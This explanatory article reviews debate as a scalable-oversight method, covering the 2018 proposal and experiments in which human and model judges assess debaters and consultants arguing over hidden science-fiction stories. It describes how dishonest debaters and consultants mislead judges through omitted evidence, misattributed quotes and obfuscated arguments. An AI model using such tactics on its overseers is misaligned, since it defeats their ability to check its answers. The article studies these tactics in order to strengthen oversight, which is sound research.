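# Human judge accuracy in debates between language models, and whether it extends to contested questions

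## How a debate experiment works and what accuracy means in it

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge, usually a person but sometimes a weaker model, knows less about the subject than the debaters. Researchers hope debate will let people supervise AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided, an aim called scalable oversight. The experiments that made debate look promising used questions with a definite right answer, and it is unsettled whether their results extend to moral and philosophical questions.

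### The 2018 proposal

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in part from people's ratings of their answers. Training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that sound true, whether or not they are. Someone with no medical training who has to rate two accounts of a drug interaction already has this problem, and more capable models will put more raters in the same position.

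Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game between two copies of a model. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. A developer would run it many times and train the model on the results, much as programs learn Go by playing against themselves. After training, the developer could skip the debate and use the model's opening answer, on the theory that a model trained this way will open with an answer that would survive the debate.

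One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers lie below a trillion. One debater, Alice, gives a total, which the judge cannot check by counting. The rules require her to say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, and subtracting that from her total gives her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it again, Bob again picks a false part, and after about forty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. The judge can therefore settle the debate with only addition, subtraction and one test for primality, and Alice is safe from being caught only if she gives the true total at the start.

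Irving and colleagues generalised this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Write q for the question and H for a judge who can do only fairly quick (polynomial-time) computations. A judge working alone computes H(q) and can solve problems in the class P. If one model may give the judge a piece of evidence x, the judge can handle questions of the form "is there an x that makes H(q, x) true?", the class NP. In a debate, an opponent replies with y, and the question becomes "is there an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y?" More rounds add more of these alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead a suitable judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount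 of memory, however long it runs. They called this an analogy and did not expect real models to get that far.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The rules of the prime-counting game guarantee this, because a false total always contains a false count for at least one half. Debates in ordinary language have no such guarantee, and the three authors treated the claim as something to test by experiment. One of their worries was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. It would lead judges to better answers than they could reach alone if they drop a bias once somebody exposes it, but further from the truth if they welcome statements that reinforce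 it.

A debater on the wrong side can also build a chain of argument so long and complicated that the honest debater finds no short rebuttal. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments", according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The 2018 theory also let the honest debater carry out an exponential number of computing steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. These protocols don't establish how well people judge debates, which only experiments with people can measure.

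### From the game to the experiment

Language models were too weak to hold useful debates in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that could not see the picture. Each debater announced a digit, one of them truthfully, and they took turns uncovering a total of six pixels. The network named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

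Nobody had a model that could reason better than its judge, so the digit experiment gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning. Later experimenters used the same design with stories instead of digits.

Those later experiments differ from the 2018 theoretical game in two ways. Experimenters assign the answers to see whether the true one wins when a capable opponent argues against it, whereas debaters in the game choose their own answers and may agree, so nobody has to lie. The game also narrows to one contested point, and a debater who switches to another line of argument loses. In the experiments, the judge reads the whole transcript, including side issues, and forms an overall impression. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, acknowledge that the original protocol is stricter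 on this point. The mathematical result therefore does not cover debates like theirs, and high accuracy in them describes how particular judges performed with particular debaters and questions.

### One question, three procedures

In an invented story, a lighthouse keeper puts out his lamp on the night a supply ship is due. The question is why he does it. One answer is that he wants the ship to turn back because there is fever on the island. The other is that he wants it to hit the rocks so that he can salvage the cargo. The full story supports the fever answer, and the experimenters have recorded this. Two copies of a language model have the full text. The judge has the question and the two answers but never sees the story.

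These steps follow the protocol of Khan and colleagues, which has three rounds and limits each argument to 150 words. One debater argues for the fever answer and the other for the salvage answer, assigned at random. Their instructions are otherwise nearly identical and do not identify the right answer.

In the opening round both debaters write at the same time, so neither can respond to the other yet. The fever debater quotes a line from the story saying that nobody who came ashore that month has left the infirmary. The salvage debater quotes a line saying that a hold like that would keep a man for ten winters. Software compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified if it matches. Both match, so the judge now has two genuine quotations that support opposing answers.

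Rebuttals fill the remaining rounds. The fever debater replies that the keeper's brother speaks the line about the hold and is talking about a different ship, and quotes the surrounding sentences. The salvage debater asks why a man who wanted to warn a ship would not use the radio. In the last round the fever debater answers with a verified quote that the radio has been dead since the storm. The salvage debater offers a sentence about the keeper sharpening boathooks, but the software cannot find it in the story and marks it unverified. The judge reads the whole transcript, picks the fever answer and puts her confidence at 80%. Her answer matches the experimenters' note, so it counts as correct.

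Some designs let the judge take part in the debate. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, whose main debates were between people, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability at every turn and chose when to stop. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who gave the right answer 80% scored −0.32, one who gave it 50% scored −1, and one who gave it 20% scored −2.32. Under this rule, judges score best on average when they report the probability they believe.

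Consultancy, the comparison procedure that Michael and colleagues introduced, removes one debater. A single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Suppose the consultant is assigned the salvage answer. It quotes the line about ten winters, and when the judge asks who is speaking, it says the keeper is. It never mentions the radio or the infirmary, and there is no opponent to bring them up. The judge may suspect an omission, but an honest consultant with no contrary evidence to show would look much the same. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a person judges a system that knows more and may not be telling the truth. To keep the comparison fair, both they and Khan and colleagues allowed the consultant turns twice as long as a single debater's.

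The unaided baseline removes the consultant too, so the judge guesses from only the question and the two candidate answers. Accuracy should be near 50% when the judge doesn't know the story, although an answer's wording can hint at whether it is correct.

### What the accuracy figure measures

Judge accuracy is the share of judgements that match the answer key. For consultancy, experimenters average judges' accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer with their accuracy when it argues for the wrong one. If judges are right 95% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, accuracy is 75%.

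Experimenters assign consultants the right answer half the time, so that a judge who believes every consultant scores only 50%. If consultants argued for the right answer nine times in ten, the same judge would score 90%, and the score would not show whether the judge could catch a false argument. In a debate one side is always right, but an irrelevant cue could reveal which. Experimenters therefore randomise the order of the answers or, when the judge is a model, run each debate in both orders, because model judges often favour one position.

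An accuracy figure also needs its baseline beside it. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% with debate, and people who saw only the question and the answers reached 60%, so the gain is 28 points. Khan and colleagues also compare that kind of gain with the largest one available:

(accuracy with the procedure − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the full text − unaided accuracy)

In an invented example, judges answer 50% of questions correctly without help, 80% with debate and 90% when they have read the story. Debate therefore closes 30 of the 40 points between judges without help and judges who read the story, or three quarters of the gap.

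This arithmetic requires an answer key. Without one, an experimenter can still record which debater won, how sure the judges were, how much they agreed with one another, and how persuasive each debater was, which researchers measure by win rate or Elo rating. But a highly skilled debater could get the same results on all of these measures whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. The experimenter must also hide the key from the judge, who would otherwise have no need for the debate.

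The answer key records the question writer's opinion. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the writer had marked as correct, and afterwards asked the debaters, who had read the stories, whether they agreed with it. The debaters rated the marked answer as fully arguable 10% of the time and as more or less wrong another 3%. From this the researchers estimated that even a perfect reader would match the key only about 92.5% of the time, which is a small problem for reading questions.

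Accuracy ignores how sure the judge was. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers the judge gets right: a calibrated judge who says 80% is right on 80% of those occasions. A common summary is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability that the judge gave to the chosen answer, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The average runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Here are two judges who each answer ten questions and get eight right:

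- Always 80% sure: (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16
- Always 95% sure: (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.18

The two judges are equally accurate, but the overconfident one has the worse score. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, though. A judge who says 50% every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.25. Khan and colleagues read lower Brier scores as better calibration, but some of the improvement may come from judges being right more often. Michael and colleagues measured calibration more directly, using expected calibration error, which groups judgements by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate. It is 0 for the judge who says 80% and 0.15 for the one who says 95%.

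### Three kinds of question

The question about the lighthouse story is a hidden-text question. The judge hasn't read the story and so has no opinion about it, the debaters can quote from the text, which determines the correct answer, and the experimenters have an answer key.

Whether coal kills more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity is a disputed factual question. Accident records and studies of air pollution can settle it, so an experimenter can write an answer key. But many judges will already have a view, perhaps a strong one, and the evidence is spread across a large literature that the debaters may describe selectively. Michael and colleagues list strong prior views among the things their experiment did not test.

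Judge accuracy is undefined for a contested question such as "Is it wrong to eat an animal that lived well and died without pain?" because there is no answer key. Informed people disagree about the answer even when they accept these facts about the animal's life and death. A debater can quote a philosopher, but the quote proves only that the philosopher held the view. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, raised a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. She said that the tests so far had answers that were clearly right or wrong, while many questions are much greyer.

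In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell consider defining the right answer to such questions as the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and no biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Experimenters cannot look that answer up, and Irving and Askell expect that people would still disagree even in that state.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2018. They had informally played a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. They found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but granted that someone could accept this and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. They asked whether debate could talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". An experimenter would need to know which sentiments were wrong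 before counting how often debate corrected them.

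## Human judges on reading questions with a hidden text

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran four experiments on whether opposing arguments help people answer questions about stories they haven't read in full. All four took their questions from the same dataset, but only the two run after 2022 found a benefit. Some experiments let judges see much more of the story than others, and not all compared debate with the same baseline.

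### The questions

Pang and colleagues published the dataset, QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), in 2022. Most of its passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who had read a whole story wrote multiple-choice questions about it and tried to make the wrong answers tempting. Other people then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the story. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong make up the hard part of the dataset. Readers with unlimited time got 89% of those right.

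Debate researchers keep the correct answer to each question and one tempting wrong answer. In a question about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people, the correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship begs a man not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The quotation doesn't identify the masters. The other side can reply that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who hasn't read it has to take that on trust.

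Judges can't rely on general knowledge because the stories are invented. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges' opening estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates.

### Two null results in 2022

For the first experiment in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through a freelancing site. A writer read the full story, wrote up to 500 characters in favour of an assigned answer, and highlighted one to three snippets as evidence. The researchers did not reveal which answer was correct until after the judging. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they convinced of a correct answer and 50 cents for each judge they convinced of a wrong one. The arguments for the two answers were independent and included no rebuttals.

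The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. Workers rotated through three conditions, in which they saw the story alone, the story with the snippets from both sides, or the story with both the snippets and the arguments. Three workers judged each question.

Quoted snippets improved workers' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. On about half the questions, both hurried and unhurried readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Accuracy on those was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets added, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. In both groups of remaining questions, workers also did worse with snippets and arguments than with snippets alone (71.2% against 74.0%, and 67.7% against 72.3%). In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored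 the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that judges needed to see rebuttals. For a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired new freelancers to write a counter-argument to each existing argument. They also chose their judges more carefully, running a pilot with 32 of 144 applicants and keeping the 16 who performed best. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgement, with the story in front of them.

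Judges could abstain, and the researchers set the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 60% sure. After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7% of the time, and abstained on the rest. With only the story and the snippets, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was 78% with arguments and 81% without. When the researchers raised the threshold for answering to 75% confidence, accuracy was 83% both with and without arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

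Poor writing does not seem to be the explanation. Four of the researchers read a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments and rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, for both correct and incorrect answers. They also found that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for incorrect answers, clearly responded to the opposing argument.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. They recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. Judges had no time limit and could ask for as many rounds as they wanted, but each extra round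 slightly lowered their score. By the end of a debate, they had seen an average of 3.5% of the story.

The researchers also ran consultancies, in which the judge hears from only one side. They repeated both formats with GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, in place of the human debaters, and kept human judges.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
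| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

When people did the arguing, judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04), and that figure barely changed when the researchers adjusted for which judges took part in which format. Timing may also have widened the gap. Debates between people began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed consultancy in June, when participants had months of practice at judging debates and were still learning how to judge a consultant.

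Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges learned to test consultants by putting together a story for the opposite answer and challenging them to disprove it, or by asking to see random passages. A dishonest consultant could simply reply that the text contained no evidence for the other side. Consultancies took four rounds on average, against 2.7 for debates, but judges scored lower in them. With human participants, judges averaged −1.24 in consultancies and −0.89 in debates. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average.

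The lack of a gain with model debaters reflects GPT-4's skill, as it was prompted in 2023, more than it reflects debate itself. GPT-4 was bad at quoting. In debates it produced 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and 35% of the material it quoted repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at lying, and an opponent adds little when the judge can already see through the lie. Judges reached the right answer in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 argued for the wrong one, but in only 74% of those in which it argued for the right one.

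### Debates between models

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the same model, which newer systems have since far surpassed. To make its arguments more persuasive, they had it write 16 drafts of each one. A second copy of the model, which like the judge could not see the story, then picked the draft most likely to win the judge's vote. The researchers limited the whole transcript to 900 words.

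The researchers recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a company that supplies data labellers, and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. They selected judges for how well they agreed with one another and for the quality of their written explanations. They did not select for correct answers, because that would have meant using the answer key to tune the experiment. The judges then worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks while the researchers adjusted the prompts and word limits.

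For the final test, the judges received 47 questions, each about a story they had not seen before, and made 953 judgements over four weeks without any feedback. The researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and that fewer than half of the hurried readers had got right. The software generated a new transcript for each judgement, so two judges with the same question read different debates about it.

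The researchers tested static and interactive versions of both debate and consultancy. In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript. In interactive debate, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. The judge could do the same with the consultant in interactive consultancy. In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the human judge read the exchange afterwards.

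Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. The advantage of debate was clear in the static versions (p = 0.001) and only just significant in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). The interactive comparison is a harder test of debate, because a judge in static consultancy cannot follow up on a suspicion. Judges in debates were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. This surprised the researchers, since asking questions lets a judge steer the debaters towards whatever is still unclear.

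The 60% baseline came from a separate experiment in which the judges answered 24 other questions without a transcript. The 28-point gain therefore comes from comparing two different batches of questions. This probably matters little, because accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% in every batch the researchers ran with GPT-4 models.

It is less certain how close 88% comes to the best possible result, because Khan and colleagues did not have their own judges answer with the story in hand. Readers with unlimited time scored 89% on hard QuALITY questions in general. If that is the ceiling, debate closed 28 of the 29 points between unaided judges and informed ones. But every such reader had answered these 47 questions correctly, so the ceiling may be 100%. In that case, debate closed 28 of 40 points, or 70% of the gap.

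### How sure the judges were

Khan and colleagues asked judges to give a confidence between 5% and 95% with each answer, and judges in debates were right more often than their confidence implied. In static debates, 65% of the questions remained after judgements with confidence below 75% were dropped, and accuracy on those was 94%. Someone using debate to label data could therefore keep the confident judgements and send the rest for further checks.

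Michael and colleagues' judges were also underconfident in debates over most of the range, but when they claimed at least 95% certainty, they were right only 88% of the time. Khan's scale stopped at 95%, so judges in that study could not report higher confidence.

Accuracy in debate also rose, to as much as 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined six judgements on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones. Each judge had read a different transcript, so pooling evened out weak debates as well as judges' mistakes, and the researchers could not say which effect mattered more.

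### Where the judges went wrong

Both teams reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong and labelled the causes. An error could have several causes, so the columns in the table do not add up to 100%. Michael and colleagues had only about 25 wrong judgements in each format with human debaters, whereas Khan and colleagues had 161 in all.

| Cause, as a share of wrong judgements | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues |
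|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant arguing the wrong side | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| Debater or consultant on the correct side used evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Judge missed something in the transcript | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Correct side did not properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% | 0% | – |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |

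The main problem in consultancy was that the consultant left out evidence, so the judge never saw it. In debate, the debater on the correct side could have supplied that evidence, but Khan and colleagues found that these debaters often overlooked a line in the story that would have settled the question, or spent the round repeating a quote they had already used. They concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

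Some errors would be harder than others for better debaters to fix. In 26% of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. In a third of the debates they got wrong, Michael and colleagues' judges made the more avoidable mistake of stopping after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, which left nobody a chance to correct them.

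### Why the later experiments found a benefit

Michael and colleagues offered three reasons why they found a gain where Parrish and colleagues did not: their judges could question the debaters, their debates could always go on for another round, and their judges never saw the story. The results from Khan and colleagues count against the first reason, since judges who could not ask questions did just as well.

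The case for longer debates is mixed. A debater who expects another round has a reason to avoid claims that an opponent can expose, and the writers in the 2022 experiments never faced more than a single counter-argument. But Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with model judges, whose accuracy was highest after one or two. None of the human judges who answered their questionnaire said they usually made up their minds after the first round, so people may make better use of a rebuttal than the models of the time did.

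Verified quotes cannot explain the change, because the 2022 judges also had them. Writers selected their snippets by highlighting the story, and clicking a snippet took the judge to that place in the text.

Better judges explain at most part of the difference in results. The judges in the two-turn experiment were the top half of a pilot group, and the arguments still did not improve their accuracy. The Mechanical Turk workers learned after every question whether they had been right, but improved by only about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. Khan's judges, however, had weeks of practice at judging debates, which nobody in the 2022 experiments had.

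A stronger model does not explain the whole difference between the two studies either. In their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues and did not select among drafts. Accuracy in static debate was still at least 86%, and debate still beat consultancy. Differences in the prompts, the stricter choice of questions or the fixed three rounds may explain the rest, but no experiment has separated their effects.

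The experiments differ most in their control groups. Parrish and colleagues gave theirs the same snippets as everyone else, so they measured what arguments add to evidence. The unaided judges in Khan's experiment had neither evidence nor arguments, so the gain from 60% to 88% combines the effects of both. A similar comparison in the single-turn experiment also shows a gain, as workers who had snippets and arguments beat workers who had only the story by one to five points in all three groups of questions. The gain is small, presumably because workers could already learn a good deal from 90 seconds with the text.

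Neither Michael nor Khan and colleagues tested human judges who saw both sides' quotes without the arguments. Khan and colleagues did test a model judge this way, and it was more accurate with the quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. In their questionnaire, 81% of the human judges said they relied mostly on quotes. So judges in these experiments may well have gained most from having two opponents search the story for evidence, and relatively little from what the opponents wrote about it.

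That would still be a point in favour of debate, because someone has to find the right quotes. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, each human consultant defended one answer and chose all the quotes the judge saw. The consultants quoted slightly more per round than the debaters did (402 characters against 362), but their judges did worse.

### Whether consultancy is a fair rival

Both positive results depend partly on debate outperforming consultancy, which is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Few people would keep using an adviser that unreliable, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on human ratings may well be right more than half the time.

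Their own figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Judges were right in 60% of the sessions with a dishonest human consultant. If honest and dishonest sessions were equally common, the overall figure of 74% implies that judges were right in about 88% of the honest ones. Suppose now that the consultant is honest in a share p of sessions and that judges behave exactly as before. Their accuracy is then:

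0.88p + 0.60(1 − p)

This reaches debate's 84% when p is about 0.86, so a consultant who argued for the truth six times out of seven would have matched debate. The required share might be lower in practice, because judges would trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right.

The half-and-half design can be defended because the people who proposed debate are worried about the cases where the model is wrong. A consultant that is right more often is no easier to catch in those cases, and the judge in this example is still fooled 40% of the time. The 10-point gap is good evidence that an opponent helps people catch a skilled liar, but poor evidence that debate would beat an ordinary assistant on ordinary questions. Fabien Roger proposed a format closer to ordinary use, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for, in a 2024 post, *Open consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges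 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline because adding a debater changes two things at once. The judge hears the case for the other answer, and each side has to argue against an opponent. *Double consultancy* separates these changes by giving the judge one consultant for each answer, neither of them trained to beat an opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports this comparison for model judges. With one speech per side, the two formats look identical to the judge. They produced the same accuracy before training, but debate produced higher accuracy as training went on. Training against an opponent therefore seems to teach models to write more useful arguments, at least for model judges. With untrained debaters like Khan's, some of the gap between debate and consultancy may come from hearing both sides,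 and the human experiments cannot show how much.

In the 2022 experiments, giving judges a few minutes with the text and some well-chosen excerpts, without any debaters, worked as well as debate. This doesn't work when the source material is too long or too technical for the judge to use, which is the situation debate is meant for.

### The judges and the questions they faced

None of the judges in the two positive experiments came straight from the general public. Most of Michael's judges were competitive debaters, and about a third belonged to the research team. Khan's judges had passed a screening that removed nine of 30 recruits, and then practiced for weeks. They knew that exactly one of the two answers was right and that they should trust only verified quotes. The Mechanical Turk workers of 2022 were closest to ordinary readers, but they too had passed a reading test, which more than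 a third of candidates failed.

Skill varied considerably even within these groups. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment got all 36 of their debates between people right, and the better half of the judges all scored at least 90%, so the weaker half must have scored well below the average of 84%. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges differed less in debate than in consultancy, where some were much easier to fool than others. A company that wanted people to supervise its models could hire and train judges as Khan and colleagues did, so the selection is not a serious problem for that purpose. But because of the selection, the 88% figure does not estimate how well voters or ordinary chatbot users would judge a debate.

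Selecting judges who agree with one another is reasonable when every question has a right answer that most careful people can find, because judges who often disagree with the others are probably making mistakes. On a question that divides informed people, the same filter could remove everyone who holds a minority view.

When Parrish and colleagues read through the arguments in their two-turn experiment, they noticed that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. The arguments for the two sides of these questions were about equally convincing, and several raters thought the answer was debatable. Parrish and colleagues suspected that such questions made reading comprehension especially difficult for debate. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had called unambiguous, so their 88% judge accuracy comes from a set with almost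 no questions of that sort.

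## Whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate

Human judges reached 88% accuracy in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where a second model selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments. Khan and colleagues compared debaters of different skill on the same kind of reading question, because a debater who is better at winning votes may also be better at winning them for the wrong answer. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Later researchers have mostly found smaller gains, and some of their results depend on restricting what the debaters may do.

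### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, so measuring it does not require an answer key. But some answers are easier to defend than others, and a debater may do well only because it was assigned the easier ones. Khan and colleagues therefore had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and averaged the results. A debater that wins 70% of the time with one set of answers and 50% after the swap averages 60%, which makes it more persuasive than its opponent.

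Win rates also depend on the opponent. To put all debaters on one scale, the researchers used Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo developed for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The ratings are those whose predicted win rates come closest to the observed ones. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Here it was Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic, writing a single draft of each argument. With 16 drafts to choose from, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60. The 201-point difference means GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them.

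A practical reason to improve debaters using their ratings rather than the judge's accuracy is that conceding can raise the judge's accuracy. It also loses the debate, which lowers the debater's rating. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a chatbot that has to defend a wrong answer will sometimes concede. If it conceded every time, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the debate would be useless to someone who didn't already know which answer was wrong. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater on the wrong side separate advice about deception, accuracy went up, usually because the debater had admitted that its answer was wrong.

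### Twenty debaters

The researchers built 20 debaters from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They used two techniques to vary how much work went into each argument, and did not train any of the debaters for this comparison.

In best-of-N sampling, which was also used with human judges, the debater writes N drafts of its argument. A model reads each draft alongside a stock reply in which the opponent just insists on its own answer, and picks the draft it would be most likely to vote for. In critique and refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several short criticisms of a draft. Another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument in response.

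Best-of-N sampling raised ratings more than critique and refinement did, although GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing from more than 16 drafts. The choice of underlying model mattered more than either technique.

The researchers ran four rounds of a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which players meet opponents with similar records, because matching every debater against every other would have taken 190 pairings. Each pair in the tournament debated 291 questions twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

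### How ratings translate into accuracy

An answer key makes it possible to rate every debater twice. Call its rating C when it argues for the correct answer and I when it argues for the incorrect one. When two different debaters meet, the chance that the correct side wins depends on the C of one and the I of the other. Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so both ratings belong to one debater and the Elo formula becomes:

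judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(C − I)/400))

The difference C − I is the correct side's advantage. When it is 0, the power of ten equals 1 and accuracy is 50%. When it is 100, the power of ten is about 0.56 and accuracy is 64%. Accuracy rises to 76% at 200 points, 85% at 300 and 91% at 400, so each further 100 points adds less.

The debater's overall skill does not appear in the formula. Here are four invented debaters:

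| Debater | C | I | Average rating | Judge accuracy against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50 | −50 | 0 | 64% |
| Birch | 250 | 150 | 200 | 64% |
| Cedar | 300 | 100 | 200 | 76% |
| Dogwood | 150 | 250 | 200 | 36% |

Birch would beat Ash in about three debates out of four. But a judge who watches two copies of Birch is no more accurate than one who watches two copies of Ash, because Birch's extra skill helps the right and wrong sides equally. Cedar is as skilled as Birch on average but gains more from arguing the right side, so its judge is more accurate. Dogwood argues better for the wrong side, so its judge is right less than half the time. Greater skill therefore helps the judge only if it widens the gap between how well a debater argues for the correct answer (C) and for the incorrect one (I).

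The formula is an approximation because it uses one number for a debater's performance on every question. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They had each of the 20 debaters argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions and counted how often the judge was right.

### The results for debaters and consultants

In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher average ratings. On the 400 new questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. When GPT-4-Turbo debated by choosing among 16 drafts, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right about 76% of the time, compared with 48% without any help. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a 200-point rating advantage for the debater with the correct answer.

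The trend was also upward when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, but weaker judges were less able to tell good debaters from bad ones. In one match, a GPT-4-Turbo debater beat a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater in 83% of debates when GPT-4-Turbo judged, in 76% when Claude 2.1 judged and in 71% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The trend also weakened when the model that picked the drafts had different preferences from the judge, so some of the benefit depended on choosing arguments to suit a particular judge.

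Khan and colleagues say that accuracy improved because optimising for the judge's approval made models relatively better at defending correct answers, but this doesn't explain why that advantage grew. The most likely explanation is that stronger debaters made better use of the text. They used more and longer verified quotes, and invented fewer quotes. A story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer than for the wrong one, so a debater that searches it thoroughly should gain more when defending the correct answer.

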